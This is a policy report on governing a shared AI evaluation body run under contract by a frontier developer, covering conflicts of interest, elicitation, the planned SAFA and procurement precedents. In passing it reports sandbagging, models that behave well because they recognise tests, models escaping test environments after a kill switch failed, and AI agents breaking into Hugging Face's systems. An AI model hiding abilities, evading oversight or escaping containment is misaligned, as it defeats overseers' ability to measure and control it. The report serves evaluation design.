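# Governing a shared AI evaluation body whose technical work is run by a frontier developer under contract

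## What a jointly run evaluation body is, and what it means for a developer to operate it

An AI evaluation body tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. A joint body is one set up by several companies, several governments or a mixture of the two, and the companies and governments that belong to it are its members. It can build its own laboratory or pay another organisation to do the technical work. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, are among the organisations with the most practice at testing the strongest models. A joint body may therefore hire a developer whose models it was set up to test.

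Suppose five frontier developers, Companies A to E, found such a body. Each pays a fifth of the budget and appoints one director to the board, and all five agree to submit new models for testing before release. The board has no laboratory, so it signs an operating contract with Company A. As operator, A supplies the staff, computers and test methods, and the joint body pays it. A tests models from B, C, D and E for some months before its own next model is due for testing. A's engineers then have to look for dangerous abilities in a product that A's managers want to sell. They report to a board on which A has a seat, using methods they have practised on A's competitors.

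### Who owes what to whom

| Party | In the example | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies A to E | Money to the joint body, and to one another acceptance of the same rules |
| Board | Five directors, one from each company | Equal treatment of all members, and direction of the operator on their behalf |
| Operator | Company A | Competent tests and full reports to the board, and secrecy about rivals' models |
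| Tested developers | Companies A to E, each in its turn | Access to the model, and truthful information about it, to the joint body |
| Outside overseer | A regulator, auditor or court with no seat in the joint body or in A | A check on board and operator, for the benefit of the public |

Company A appears in the first four rows, which causes most of the difficulty. As operator, A owes the board an unsparing report on its own new model, but as the tested developer it would prefer a mild one. A's director then helps decide whether the report was good enough, and perhaps whether to renew A's contract. Each obligation is reasonable on its own, but A owes several of them to a board it partly controls.

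The table is slightly less clear-cut for governments, because a government that joins as a member gains a vote over the operator but is no longer an outsider. If the same ministry is later expected to act as overseer, it will be reviewing decisions it helped make.

### Four jobs inside "running the body"

Running an evaluation body involves at least four separate jobs: writing the standards, conducting the tests, judging the results and publishing them. A company said to run one may do some or all of these jobs.

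An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the joint body's standard requires extra safeguards before release for any model that can reliably break into a company network without human help. Somebody had to write that standard and choose the word "reliably". A's laboratory then sets up 20 simulated break-ins, and the model completes six. The test does not settle whether six out of 20 is reliable, so somebody has to judge that. Finally, somebody decides who learns of the result, and whether they get the count, the method or only the verdict.

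An operating contract can give A the second job and leave the other three with the board, but a loosely drafted one can give A all four. If the contract says only that A will "carry out evaluations", A's reports will probably include conclusions, and a board without technical staff of its own will tend to adopt them. The job of writing the standard can pass to A in the same way, since the people who run the tests are the natural ones to ask what the next version should contain. A would then be helping to set a threshold while knowing, earlier than anyone else, whether its next model is likely to fall above or below it.

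Different organizations can write the standards, test against them, and develop the models, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, a shared effort to turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical assessment criteria. Appia would write the specifications, and third parties would check whether a model or a piece of infrastructure conforms to them. Neither role has to be filled by a company whose own model is being assessed.

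### Evaluation, elicitation and held-out tests

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The break-in exercise tests what a model can do. To study behaviour, testers might give the model an ordinary office task and watch whether it goes beyond its instructions. To study safeguards, they might take a model that normally refuses to help with weapons and try to persuade it to help.

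Results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. In the example, the model completed six of 20 break-ins after one plain instruction. With a command line, a place to keep notes and ten attempts at each target, the same model might complete 13. Both figures are accurate, but the second is usually more useful for safety purposes, because a real attacker will not stop at one plain instruction and a test with too little elicitation understates the danger.

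This gives the operator subtle influence over the results. A high score on a test for dangerous abilities is bad for the developer, so A gains an advantage if it puts less effort into elicitation on its own model than on B's. It can do this without falsifying anything, by stopping a little sooner. A also knows its own model better than any outsider and could elicit more from it, but whether it does depends on incentives and supervision, not just skill.

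A held-out test uses material that the testers keep from the developers whose models will take it. A developer that has seen the questions can train on them, deliberately or because they slipped into its training data, and the score then measures memory as much as ability. The testers can keep the material from B to E as usual, but A, as the operator, must handle it to run the test. Unless something separates A's evaluation staff from the people who train A's models, the test is not held out from A.

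### Two arrangements that look similar

Developers routinely test their own models. This involves no rival's secrets, and readers know that the company tested its own model, so they can discount the results accordingly. Readers will discount a joint body's verdict less because it carries the names of all its members. But when the developer that operates the body tests its own model under the body's name, it has the same conflict of interest as it would in its own in-house testing.

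A developer can also hire an outside evaluator. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar commitment in an accord with the White House. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. Some also promise places for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal models and records. An evaluator of this sort has the weakness of depending on the developer for its fee and its access, but it normally has no competing model to sell and gains no authority over the developer's rivals.

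In the arrangement with Company A, the board is the customer and A tests every developer's models. A faces the self-assessment problem each time it releases its own model. It faces a different problem each time a competitor releases one, because A then holds the competitor's unreleased model and can influence its test result. Contract terms borrowed from auditing or from in-house testing will cover only one of these problems.

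### Where shared bodies stood in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, is the existing industry body most similar to a shared evaluation body. Its launch statement, *Our purpose*, presented it as one way for companies to discuss and act on AI safety together, with an advisory board to guide its strategy. The statement named safety standards and evaluations as areas that needed work, but this is quite different from setting up a laboratory that receives members' models and returns findings on them. The Forum shows that competing developers will join the same organisation, but it is little evidence of whether they would let one member test the others' models.

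Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, proposed something much closer to a joint body on 14 July 2026. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under a federal regulator. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

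ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes Hassabis's proposal for a standards body that would write assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to conduct tests in areas relevant to national security. The tests would cover cyber, biological and other threats, and how well a model withstands attempts to get round its guardrails. Once the protocol had proved itself, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. Benchmarks would define which models count as frontier, and start-ups and universities working below that line would be exempt. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if one became necessary.

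Hassabis's proposal relies on industry for money and on public institutions for part of the testing. He argued that funding should come mostly from industry so that the body could attract talent and afford computing power. That is an argument for giving the body its own laboratory, which matters to anyone citing the proposal in support of having a developer run the testing. His timetable could still apply to a developer-operator, which would then have each competitor's next model for up to a month before its public release.

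Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had endorsed the proposal within about a week. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report from the same week that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under that design, government would make the final decision, and which company runs the tests would matter less.

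### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The federal route then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before government went any further.

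On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of the Hassabis proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed sources and reported a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Most of the published detail comes from that one report. Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified it, and OpenAI's statement confirms the joint work but not the particulars.

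李 gives the fullest list of SAFA's intended tasks:

- support for third-party tests of models before deployment;
- rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- a working definition of what it takes to honour the voluntary commitments that developers have already made;
- accreditation of independent auditing firms and of individual auditors.

Most of this work is writing standards and licensing others to test and judge. Whether SAFA will run tests itself is undecided. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to handle increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) mentions the same doubt, about both technical expertise and money. Some in the group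 want to add tests to those CAISI runs, but the division of work between the two bodies has not been settled.

SAFA's decision on whether to test matters to anyone drafting an operating contract. If it decides to test, it will need a laboratory within months, and the quick solution would be to hire one of its three founders, which already have the staff and computers. This is not among the options that 李 reports, so a developer-run SAFA is for now only a possibility.

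The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser are no more settled. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. According to ETV Bharat, the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 relays a caution that some people on the list had not been formally approached and that some may no longer be in contention. Two possible scientific advisers are more relevant to the body's independence. Beth Barnes leads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to one of the companies that SAFA would cover. Because expertise in this field is scarce, a joint body will encounter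 ties like his even if it never hires a developer to run its technical work.

Membership is also an open question. Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected in the first round, but SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide whose models need evaluation, and those could bring them in later. Critics see an emerging barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". The Decoder had judged in July that the exemption for smaller developers avoided this kind of accusation. Gomez evidently disagreed, and his case would be stronger if one of the founders also ran the body's laboratory.

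SAFA's enforcement powers were still unspecified in late September. In October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as still working on different versions of voluntary self-regulation. SAFA's launch was still unconfirmed in early December.

### What stands in for a precedent

No frontier developer has been confirmed to operate a shared evaluation body under contract, so the evidence has to come from arrangements that share some of its features. The Forum and SAFA have competing developers as members, but no developer operates either one. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators have experience with access, secrecy and publication inside a developer, though their work covers one company at a time.

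Older institutions provide precedents for more of the contract's terms. The US Department of Energy owns most of the national laboratories that Hassabis wanted to involve, and it pays contractors to run them. Decades of practice have produced detailed terms for how an owner directs such a contractor, pays it, takes over its staff and replaces it. These terms are well suited to controlling a capable operator that knows more than its board does, but less so to evaluating Company A's own model. A laboratory contractor does not usually have its own product under evaluation, and its owner is a government department rather than a committee of its competitors.

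## Deciding which work, if any, to give to a developer

The members of a joint body have to decide whether to hire a developer at all, and for which tasks, before they negotiate the terms of an operating contract. The case for hiring one is mostly practical. Testing a frontier model takes people who can draw out its dangerous abilities, enough computing power to run it thousands of times, and secure premises, where the model has to stay until release. Company A already has all of this because it builds and tests its own models.

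### What a developer brings

Some of the skill needed to build evaluations is hard to acquire outside a developer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen. The test's designers may need prompting strategies, questions from specialists, classified data on existing pathogens and ways round the model's safeguards. The memo lists high expertise and low cost as the advantages of leaving such work to AI companies. It also recommends that, where a risk is near and no adequate test exists, the capable organisation that can build one fastest should do so. That organisation would often be a developer.

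Independent evaluators are small by comparison. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. One of them, the non-profit SecureBio, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model's biological abilities before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

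A weak test can also do more harm than a biased one. If an independent team with four days and little computing power misses that a model can break into company networks, the joint body will pass the model in good faith. Company A would probably have found the problem in a rival's model, and it has a commercial reason to look hard. If it ran the tests in the five-company example, the other four developers would get a skilled and motivated examiner.

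This is a serious argument, but some of the evidence for it concerns access, not skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". A joint body could change that by requiring its members to give non-profit evaluators 20 days of access, five times as long as SecureBio had. The evaluators would still be short of people and computing power.

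The case for using a developer because its premises are secure has also weakened. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped their test environments. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A new laboratory might not contain models any better, but a board should inspect a developer's containment before paying for it.

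### What a contract can and cannot repair

The main objection is still that A would examine its own product. Besides putting less effort into elicitation, A could tamper with the model beforehand. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on "sandbagging", in which developers prompt or train a model to hide particular abilities or to reach a chosen score. An outside tester might also miss this, but would at least have a reason to look for it.

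A second objection, from the rivals, is that A's staff would learn before B's release what B's next model does well, where it fails and roughly when it will reach the market. A might also be too keen to find faults in the model, since A would profit from a false alarm that delayed B by a month.

A contract can deal with a good deal of this:

- It can fix the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget for every model, and require logs that let a second team repeat a sample of the tests.
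- It can keep rivals' models on separate machines and record who opens them.
- It can oblige the test staff to send results to the board without passing them through A's managers.

These terms work where somebody else can check the result. They work much less well for elicitation on A's own model, because the logs don't show what else A could have tried. A sensible contract would therefore have another organisation test A's models. An engineer who spends a month working with B's model will also remember what she learned, whatever the contract says. Separate teams and waiting periods reduce the damage, but the experience of Scale AI suggests that B may not trust them.

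### How Scale AI's position changed in four months

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the government body since renamed CAISI, chose it as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's research arm and the institute would jointly develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could then volunteer their models for testing by Scale and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive. A developer that wanted to be a shared body's operator would make much the same argument to its board.

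That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the stake carried no voting rights and cost around $15 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, puts the price at $14.35 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board.

To reassure its customers, Scale promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. It also said that Wang would take no part in daily operations and that its conflict rules included recusal. Even so, Fortune (2025) wrote that Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to cut ties, and that Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull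 back. OpenAI's finance chief at first indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days Fortune reported that it was phasing the work out.

This shows that competitors may leave on suspicion alone, at least when they have somewhere else to go. It does not show that Meta saw a rival's data. These customers were buying training data, which other firms also sell. Members of a joint body might find it harder to leave, and might hand over less instead.

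It is unclear what became of Scale's evaluation role, since neither Scale nor the government appears to have announced a result, a renewal or an end to the agreement. CAISI now tests models under direct agreements with the developers. It had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before it chose Scale, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CIO Dive reports. These agreements are consistent with the Scale arrangement having quietly ended, but they do not prove that it did, and they are even weaker evidence that Meta's investment was the cause.

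A standard change-of-ownership clause might not have helped. Such clauses often take effect when somebody acquires control, and Meta acquired slightly less than half of the company and no votes. CNBC reported that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition, according to The Decoder (2025). A clause suited to an evaluation body would need lower and broader triggers:

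- any stake above a small threshold, say 5%, voting or not, held by a company whose models the body tests;
- a senior manager's move to such a company, or a director's employment there;
- a large new commercial agreement with such a company.

The Meta deal would have met all three conditions. The clause could have required Scale to give notice before signing, suspended Scale's access to unreleased models and held-out tests, and let the institute end the agreement without penalty. It could not have erased what Scale's staff already knew or provided a replacement evaluator.

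If Company A is the operator, a clause of this kind matters less, because the operator is a competitor from the start. It would still matter if A merged with B or B bought a stake in A, because C, D and E would then face an operator with two products to protect.

### The other candidates

A joint body can hire its own staff, who would have no model to sell. Recruiting them takes time, though, and many would come from the developers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Hiring a former employee of A is still less of a problem than relying on a current one.

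A non-profit evaluator could start sooner. Such evaluators usually have little time with the models and little computing power, but the members could provide more of both. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate model access on evaluators' behalf, which would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. A joint body could do the same. However, a small non-profit might struggle to test five developers' models at once.

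A government institute has legal authority behind it and can handle secrets. Under CAISI's May 2026 agreements, developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI has also run tests without a developer as operator, including an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro listed by NIST, its parent agency. But the doubts within the SAFA working group about CAISI's resources apply here. CAISI's priorities can also change with the administration, as when it updated the terms of its agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Australia plans to divide the work between two bodies. Under proposals of November 2026, a new regulator would enforce mandatory duties, including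 independent evaluation, and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

The board could also rotate the work among developers. Elon Musk proposed in September that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. If developer A is the operator one year and developer B the next, each still tests its own models during its turn. If the board instead assigns every new model to a rival, no developer tests its own, but over time each developer's secrets reach several competitors. Two companies that expect to examine each other may also learn to write mild reports. Assigning two rivals to each model would make that harder, at roughly twice the cost.

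Finally, a developer could supply only the infrastructure. A would provide computers and perhaps maintain the test software, while an independent team chose the tests, ran them and reported the results. This keeps A's judgement out of the evaluation. The secrecy problem remains, because whoever runs the machines may see when a rival's model arrives and what the testers ask it. Renting from a cloud company instead may not help, because Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and train frontier models.

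### What an FFRDC owes in return for its access

US agencies have an older way to buy outside technical judgement, the federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). An agency funds an FFRDC to meet a special, long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. A university, a non-profit or a company runs the centre. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs.

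An FFRDC gets access that an ordinary contractor does not, including to sensitive government data and its suppliers' proprietary data. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires it to operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free from organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The rules also restrain it from using its position to compete with private firms. A 2025 rewrite of the regulation, *Part 35* (2025), gathers the rules on FFRDCs into one subpart, with separate sections on sponsoring agreements, limits on creating new centres, periodic review and termination.

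Company A could not meet these terms. A company may run an FFRDC as a separate unit, but A would be assessing its own products and those of its direct competitors, which is a clear organisational conflict of interest. Anyone who cites the national laboratories as a precedent for having a developer as operator therefore has to explain why a joint body should grant similar access without the condition that the US government attaches to it.

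The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using existing FFRDCs for frontier AI. The proposal concerns Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors, and leaves the final decision to government agencies. It names four candidates:

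- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The proposal relies mainly on the centres' independence. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the developers they would assess. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It is less certain that those staff can get the most out of a frontier model. Their experience in AI and cybersecurity is relevant, but they do not practise this daily, as a developer's test team does.

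A joint body also faces a legal obstacle. According to FindLaw's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC's sponsor is a federal agency, and where several agencies share a centre, one must act as primary sponsor. An association of companies cannot sponsor a centre, so SAFA would need an agency willing to let a centre take on SAFA's work.

### Sorting the tasks

These candidates are good at different things, which is a reason to assign tasks separately. Thurnherr and colleagues offer a method for doing so, written for governments deciding who should design a test. A joint body also needs someone to run the test, but the method still carries over fairly well because, as they point out, designing and running a test are not clearly separate jobs, and interpreting a result can require close knowledge of how the test was developed.

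The memo promises nine criteria but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

1. how rare the necessary subject expertise is;
2. whether the work needs classified information;
3. how urgently the test is needed;
4. how strongly the test's developer wants to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

1. how much access to the model it requires;
2. what it costs;
3. what technical skill it demands;
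4. how easily others can verify that the test works.

Deciding who should do a task takes two steps. The first is to identify who is capable of it. The second is to determine which capable candidate would be quickest or most efficient, and whether that candidate is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If the candidate's interests differ from the public's, the decision depends on whether a public body could detect a defective test, and how long that would take.

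**A biological-weapons test** involves two separate tasks. Thurnherr and colleagues assign the first, testing for detailed instructions on advanced weapons, to government institutes because it may need classified information, deep access to the model and a tester who doesn't benefit from finding a low risk. An FFRDC with the right clearances could also qualify. For the second, testing whether a model helps people use unclassified knowledge, they recommend funding several third parties and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. An organisation like SecureBio is well suited to this second task. Company A could contribute a test that others can check, but it doesn't need to run the whole programme.

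**A test for deceptive behaviour** is harder to assign. The memo does not work through this case, though it notes that deception is difficult to assess without methods that examine a model's inner workings. Those methods require deep access and rare technical skill, so Company A easily passes the first step, but it fails the second. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models now recognise tests so well that researchers are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching. If a model can behave well because it has noticed the test, a clean result is weak evidence and a poor test is hard to detect, which makes a tester with a conflict of interest least acceptable here. A should not test its own model for deception, and B is unlikely to want A examining its model's internals. An independent team working on the tested developer's premises is the better choice,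 with that developer's engineers supplying tools and access.

**Maintaining a test platform** is the easiest of the three to give to a developer. The platform is the software that sends tasks to a model, gives it tools and records what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes one called Inspect, so a joint body could start from that. The code requires no classified information and need not be specific to any model, and outsiders can read it and rerun it. If A introduced an error that favoured its own model, B's engineers could find it. Hosting live tests is harder to give to a developer, because rivals' models and held-out questions would pass through A's machines.

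The table extends this reasoning to the main functions of a joint body.

| Function | Suitable operator | What a developer may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds and judging results | Board, with its own technical advisers | Comment, as any member may | A developer would be deciding the fate of its own model |
| Classified biological or cyber tests | Government institute or FFRDC | Supply its model, with safeguards removed where necessary | Needs clearances and a high degree of independence |
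| Unclassified biological tests | Several non-profit evaluators | Offer tests that others can verify | Subject expertise matters more than deep model access |
| Cyber tests without access to model internals | Non-profit evaluators or the body's own staff | Offer tests; test rivals' models if those rivals agree | Others can repeat the tests |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Independent team on the tested developer's premises | Supply access, tools and engineers for its own model | Deep access is necessary and bad tests are hard to detect |
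| Writing and keeping held-out tests | The body's own staff or a non-profit | Nothing | A developer that has seen the tests can train on them |
| All tests of the operator's own models | Any capable organisation except the operator | Supply access and information | No contract term reliably detects weak elicitation |
| Maintaining test software | Developer, non-profit or the body's own staff | Full responsibility, with open code | Outsiders can find and correct errors |
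| Supplying computing power | A supplier with no frontier model, if one has the capacity | Supply machines that an independent team controls | Capacity is scarce, but the host may learn rivals' secrets |

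## Finding and treating the operator's conflicts of interest

A contractor has an organisational conflict of interest when its other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. Company A has such a conflict before it runs any tests. Before the board signs an operating contract, it needs to know which tasks the conflict affects and what it can do about each. US procurement officials face a similar problem when they hire a company to advise on an industry in which it also trades, and a joint body can borrow many of their terms and remedies.

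### Three classes of conflict

Procurement lawyers recognise three main classes, which Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) lists while comparing two disputes. The Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed formal definitions in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). In plain terms:

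- **unequal access to information** means that a contractor has seen non-public information that would help it win a contract and that other bidders lack;
- **biased ground rules** means that a contractor has influenced the requirements or scoring criteria for a competition it may enter;
- **impaired objectivity** means that a contractor has a financial or other interest in giving advice that is not impartial.

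Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly hurt competitors. Impaired objectivity hurts the customer, who gets bad advice even if no competitor loses anything.

### Where the US rules stand

In December 2022 Congress ordered regulators to write these classes into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The January 2025 proposal would do so, but the government began rewriting the whole regulation later that year, and the proposal is still pending. According to a notice to contracting officers from the Department of Commerce (2025), the rewritten Part 3, where the new definitions were supposed to go, leaves the subject to later policy.

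Agencies meanwhile use an interim text of Part 9, *FAR Overhaul*, which keeps the older conflict rules. These rules follow two broad principles: preventing roles that might bias a contractor's judgement, and preventing unfair competitive advantage. They do not define the three classes by name. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed a permanent version of Part 9 on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) found no substantive change to the conflict rules in the proposed version.

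A private joint body does not have to follow any of this. But if its operating contract says only that A must "comply with the FAR" on conflicts, it will not include the definitions or the fuller list of remedies in the 2025 proposal. Copying the wanted wording into the contract is safer.

### How the classes apply to Company A

A gets unequal access to information every time a rival delivers an unreleased model. In federal cases, the information comes from the government and could help the contractor win another government contract, whereas A would get its information from competitors and could use it to win their customers. The federal concern still applies, because the FAR warns that a contractor may use the leverage of its contract to obtain other companies' secrets, and B would give A its model only because the joint body's rules required it.

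One person's knowledge can be enough to cause a dispute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests against federal contract awards, upheld a protest by Health Net because a competitor had won the contract after using a former senior official to prepare its proposal. The official had seen non-public information about Health Net's performance on the existing contract, which created the appearance of an unfair advantage. The winner had not told the contracting officer about the problem, so he never considered it.

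Biased ground rules arise when A writes a test that its own model will take. Suppose A's engineers know that their next model is good at finding software flaws but poor at moving through a network undetected. A test that counts only complete break-ins will give the model a low score, while one that scores each step separately will show its skill at finding flaws. An honest engineer could defend either design, so the board would struggle to show that A had chosen the first to get a low score.

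The FAR restricts companies less when several of them share the drafting. In one of its examples, two toolmakers represent their trade institute and help refine a specification under government supervision, and both may still supply the item. That is a reasonable model for standards that all five members draft together under the board's control, but not for a test that A writes alone in its own laboratory.

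A's objectivity can be impaired when it tests B's model as well as when it tests its own. GAO has recognised impaired objectivity when a firm evaluates its own earlier work and when it makes recommendations about products made by itself or a competitor. In the second situation, GAO asks whether the firm's judgement could directly influence its own well-being. A's judgement of B's model plainly could, so excusing A from testing its own model removes only part of the conflict.

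In another FAR example that closely resembles this case, a regulator hires Contractor X to help process licence applications, and X must not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards. Company A's conflict would be worse than X's, because A would itself be one of the applicants.

### Harshness, leniency and mutual leniency

The two obvious biases are leniency towards A's own model and harshness towards everyone else's, and the leniency is less likely to be noticed. If A exaggerates a danger in B's model, B has a strong reason to complain and engineers who can examine the logs. But no tested developer is treated unfairly when A is lenient towards its own model, and the other members may never see enough of that model to object.

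Developers who expect to test one another have a reason to be lenient. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million in sales, which its four rivals share equally. Developer A then gains $25 million if it exaggerates a danger and delays developer B by a month. But if B will test A's next model, B may retaliate with the same delay, and A would lose $100 million. A therefore does better by being lenient whenever it puts the chance of retaliation above one in four. All five developers can reach the same conclusion without discussing it, and then nobody inside the joint body has a reason to complain.

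If the operator is permanent, B cannot retaliate by testing A. However, A still needs other members' votes to renew its contract, even if A is recused from the vote, so it has a reason to please the members whose support it needs. Developers outside the joint body have no vote, so if the body ever tests their models, A would risk very little by being harsh towards them.

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers would judge one another. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that US and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this unlikely because the competition is so ferocious. Their doubt is about whether rivals would agree to the reviews, so it is little evidence of how rivals would score each other's models.

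The evidence for leniency is somewhat better, though it comes from accounting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research showing that financial auditors' incentives systematically biased their findings in management's favour. It also cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen did not compete with Enron, so the case supports the worry that A would be lenient to please members who vote on its contract. The worry that A would be harsh towards rivals is still an inference from its incentives, although a reasonable one.

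### Remedies, from refusal to disclosure

The simplest remedy is to refuse A the contract. This prevents all three conflicts for A, and federal agencies sometimes exclude bidders over such conflicts. When an Air Force contracting officer excluded Leidos from a procurement because of its proposed subcontractor's role in a related programme, GAO upheld the decision and accepted that neither a firewall nor a proposed recusal had solved the problem.

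If the board refuses to use the developer, it must find another evaluator, which may have ties of its own. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR, where people involved in the investigation work, told Curi that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the foundation's board after the investigation had ended. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who depend on one company's repeat business, own shares in it or later take jobs there. The evaluation body's board can limit these conflicts without asking an evaluator to give up its main business. The refusal has failed if the replacement comes to depend on one developer for most of its income, or keeps missing dangers that others find soon after release.

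If the board does hire A, it can exclude A from some tests, starting with those of A's own models. The board should choose the substitute itself because, under the 2025 proposal, an unconflicted subcontractor reduces the risk only if the conflicted company has no influence over how the subcontractor does the work. A substitute that A selects, briefs and pays would not meet that condition.

Excluding A from testing its own model stops it from going easy on itself, but doesn't stop it from being harsh towards rivals or remove its access to their models. Exclusion can also help A. If the substitute is less skilled at elicitation, A's model will look safer than its rivals' models because a weaker team tested it. The board can check for this by having both teams test the same model from B. If A's team gets the model to complete 13 of 20 break-ins and the substitute gets it to complete only eight,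 the board has little reason to trust the substitute's mild report on A's model.

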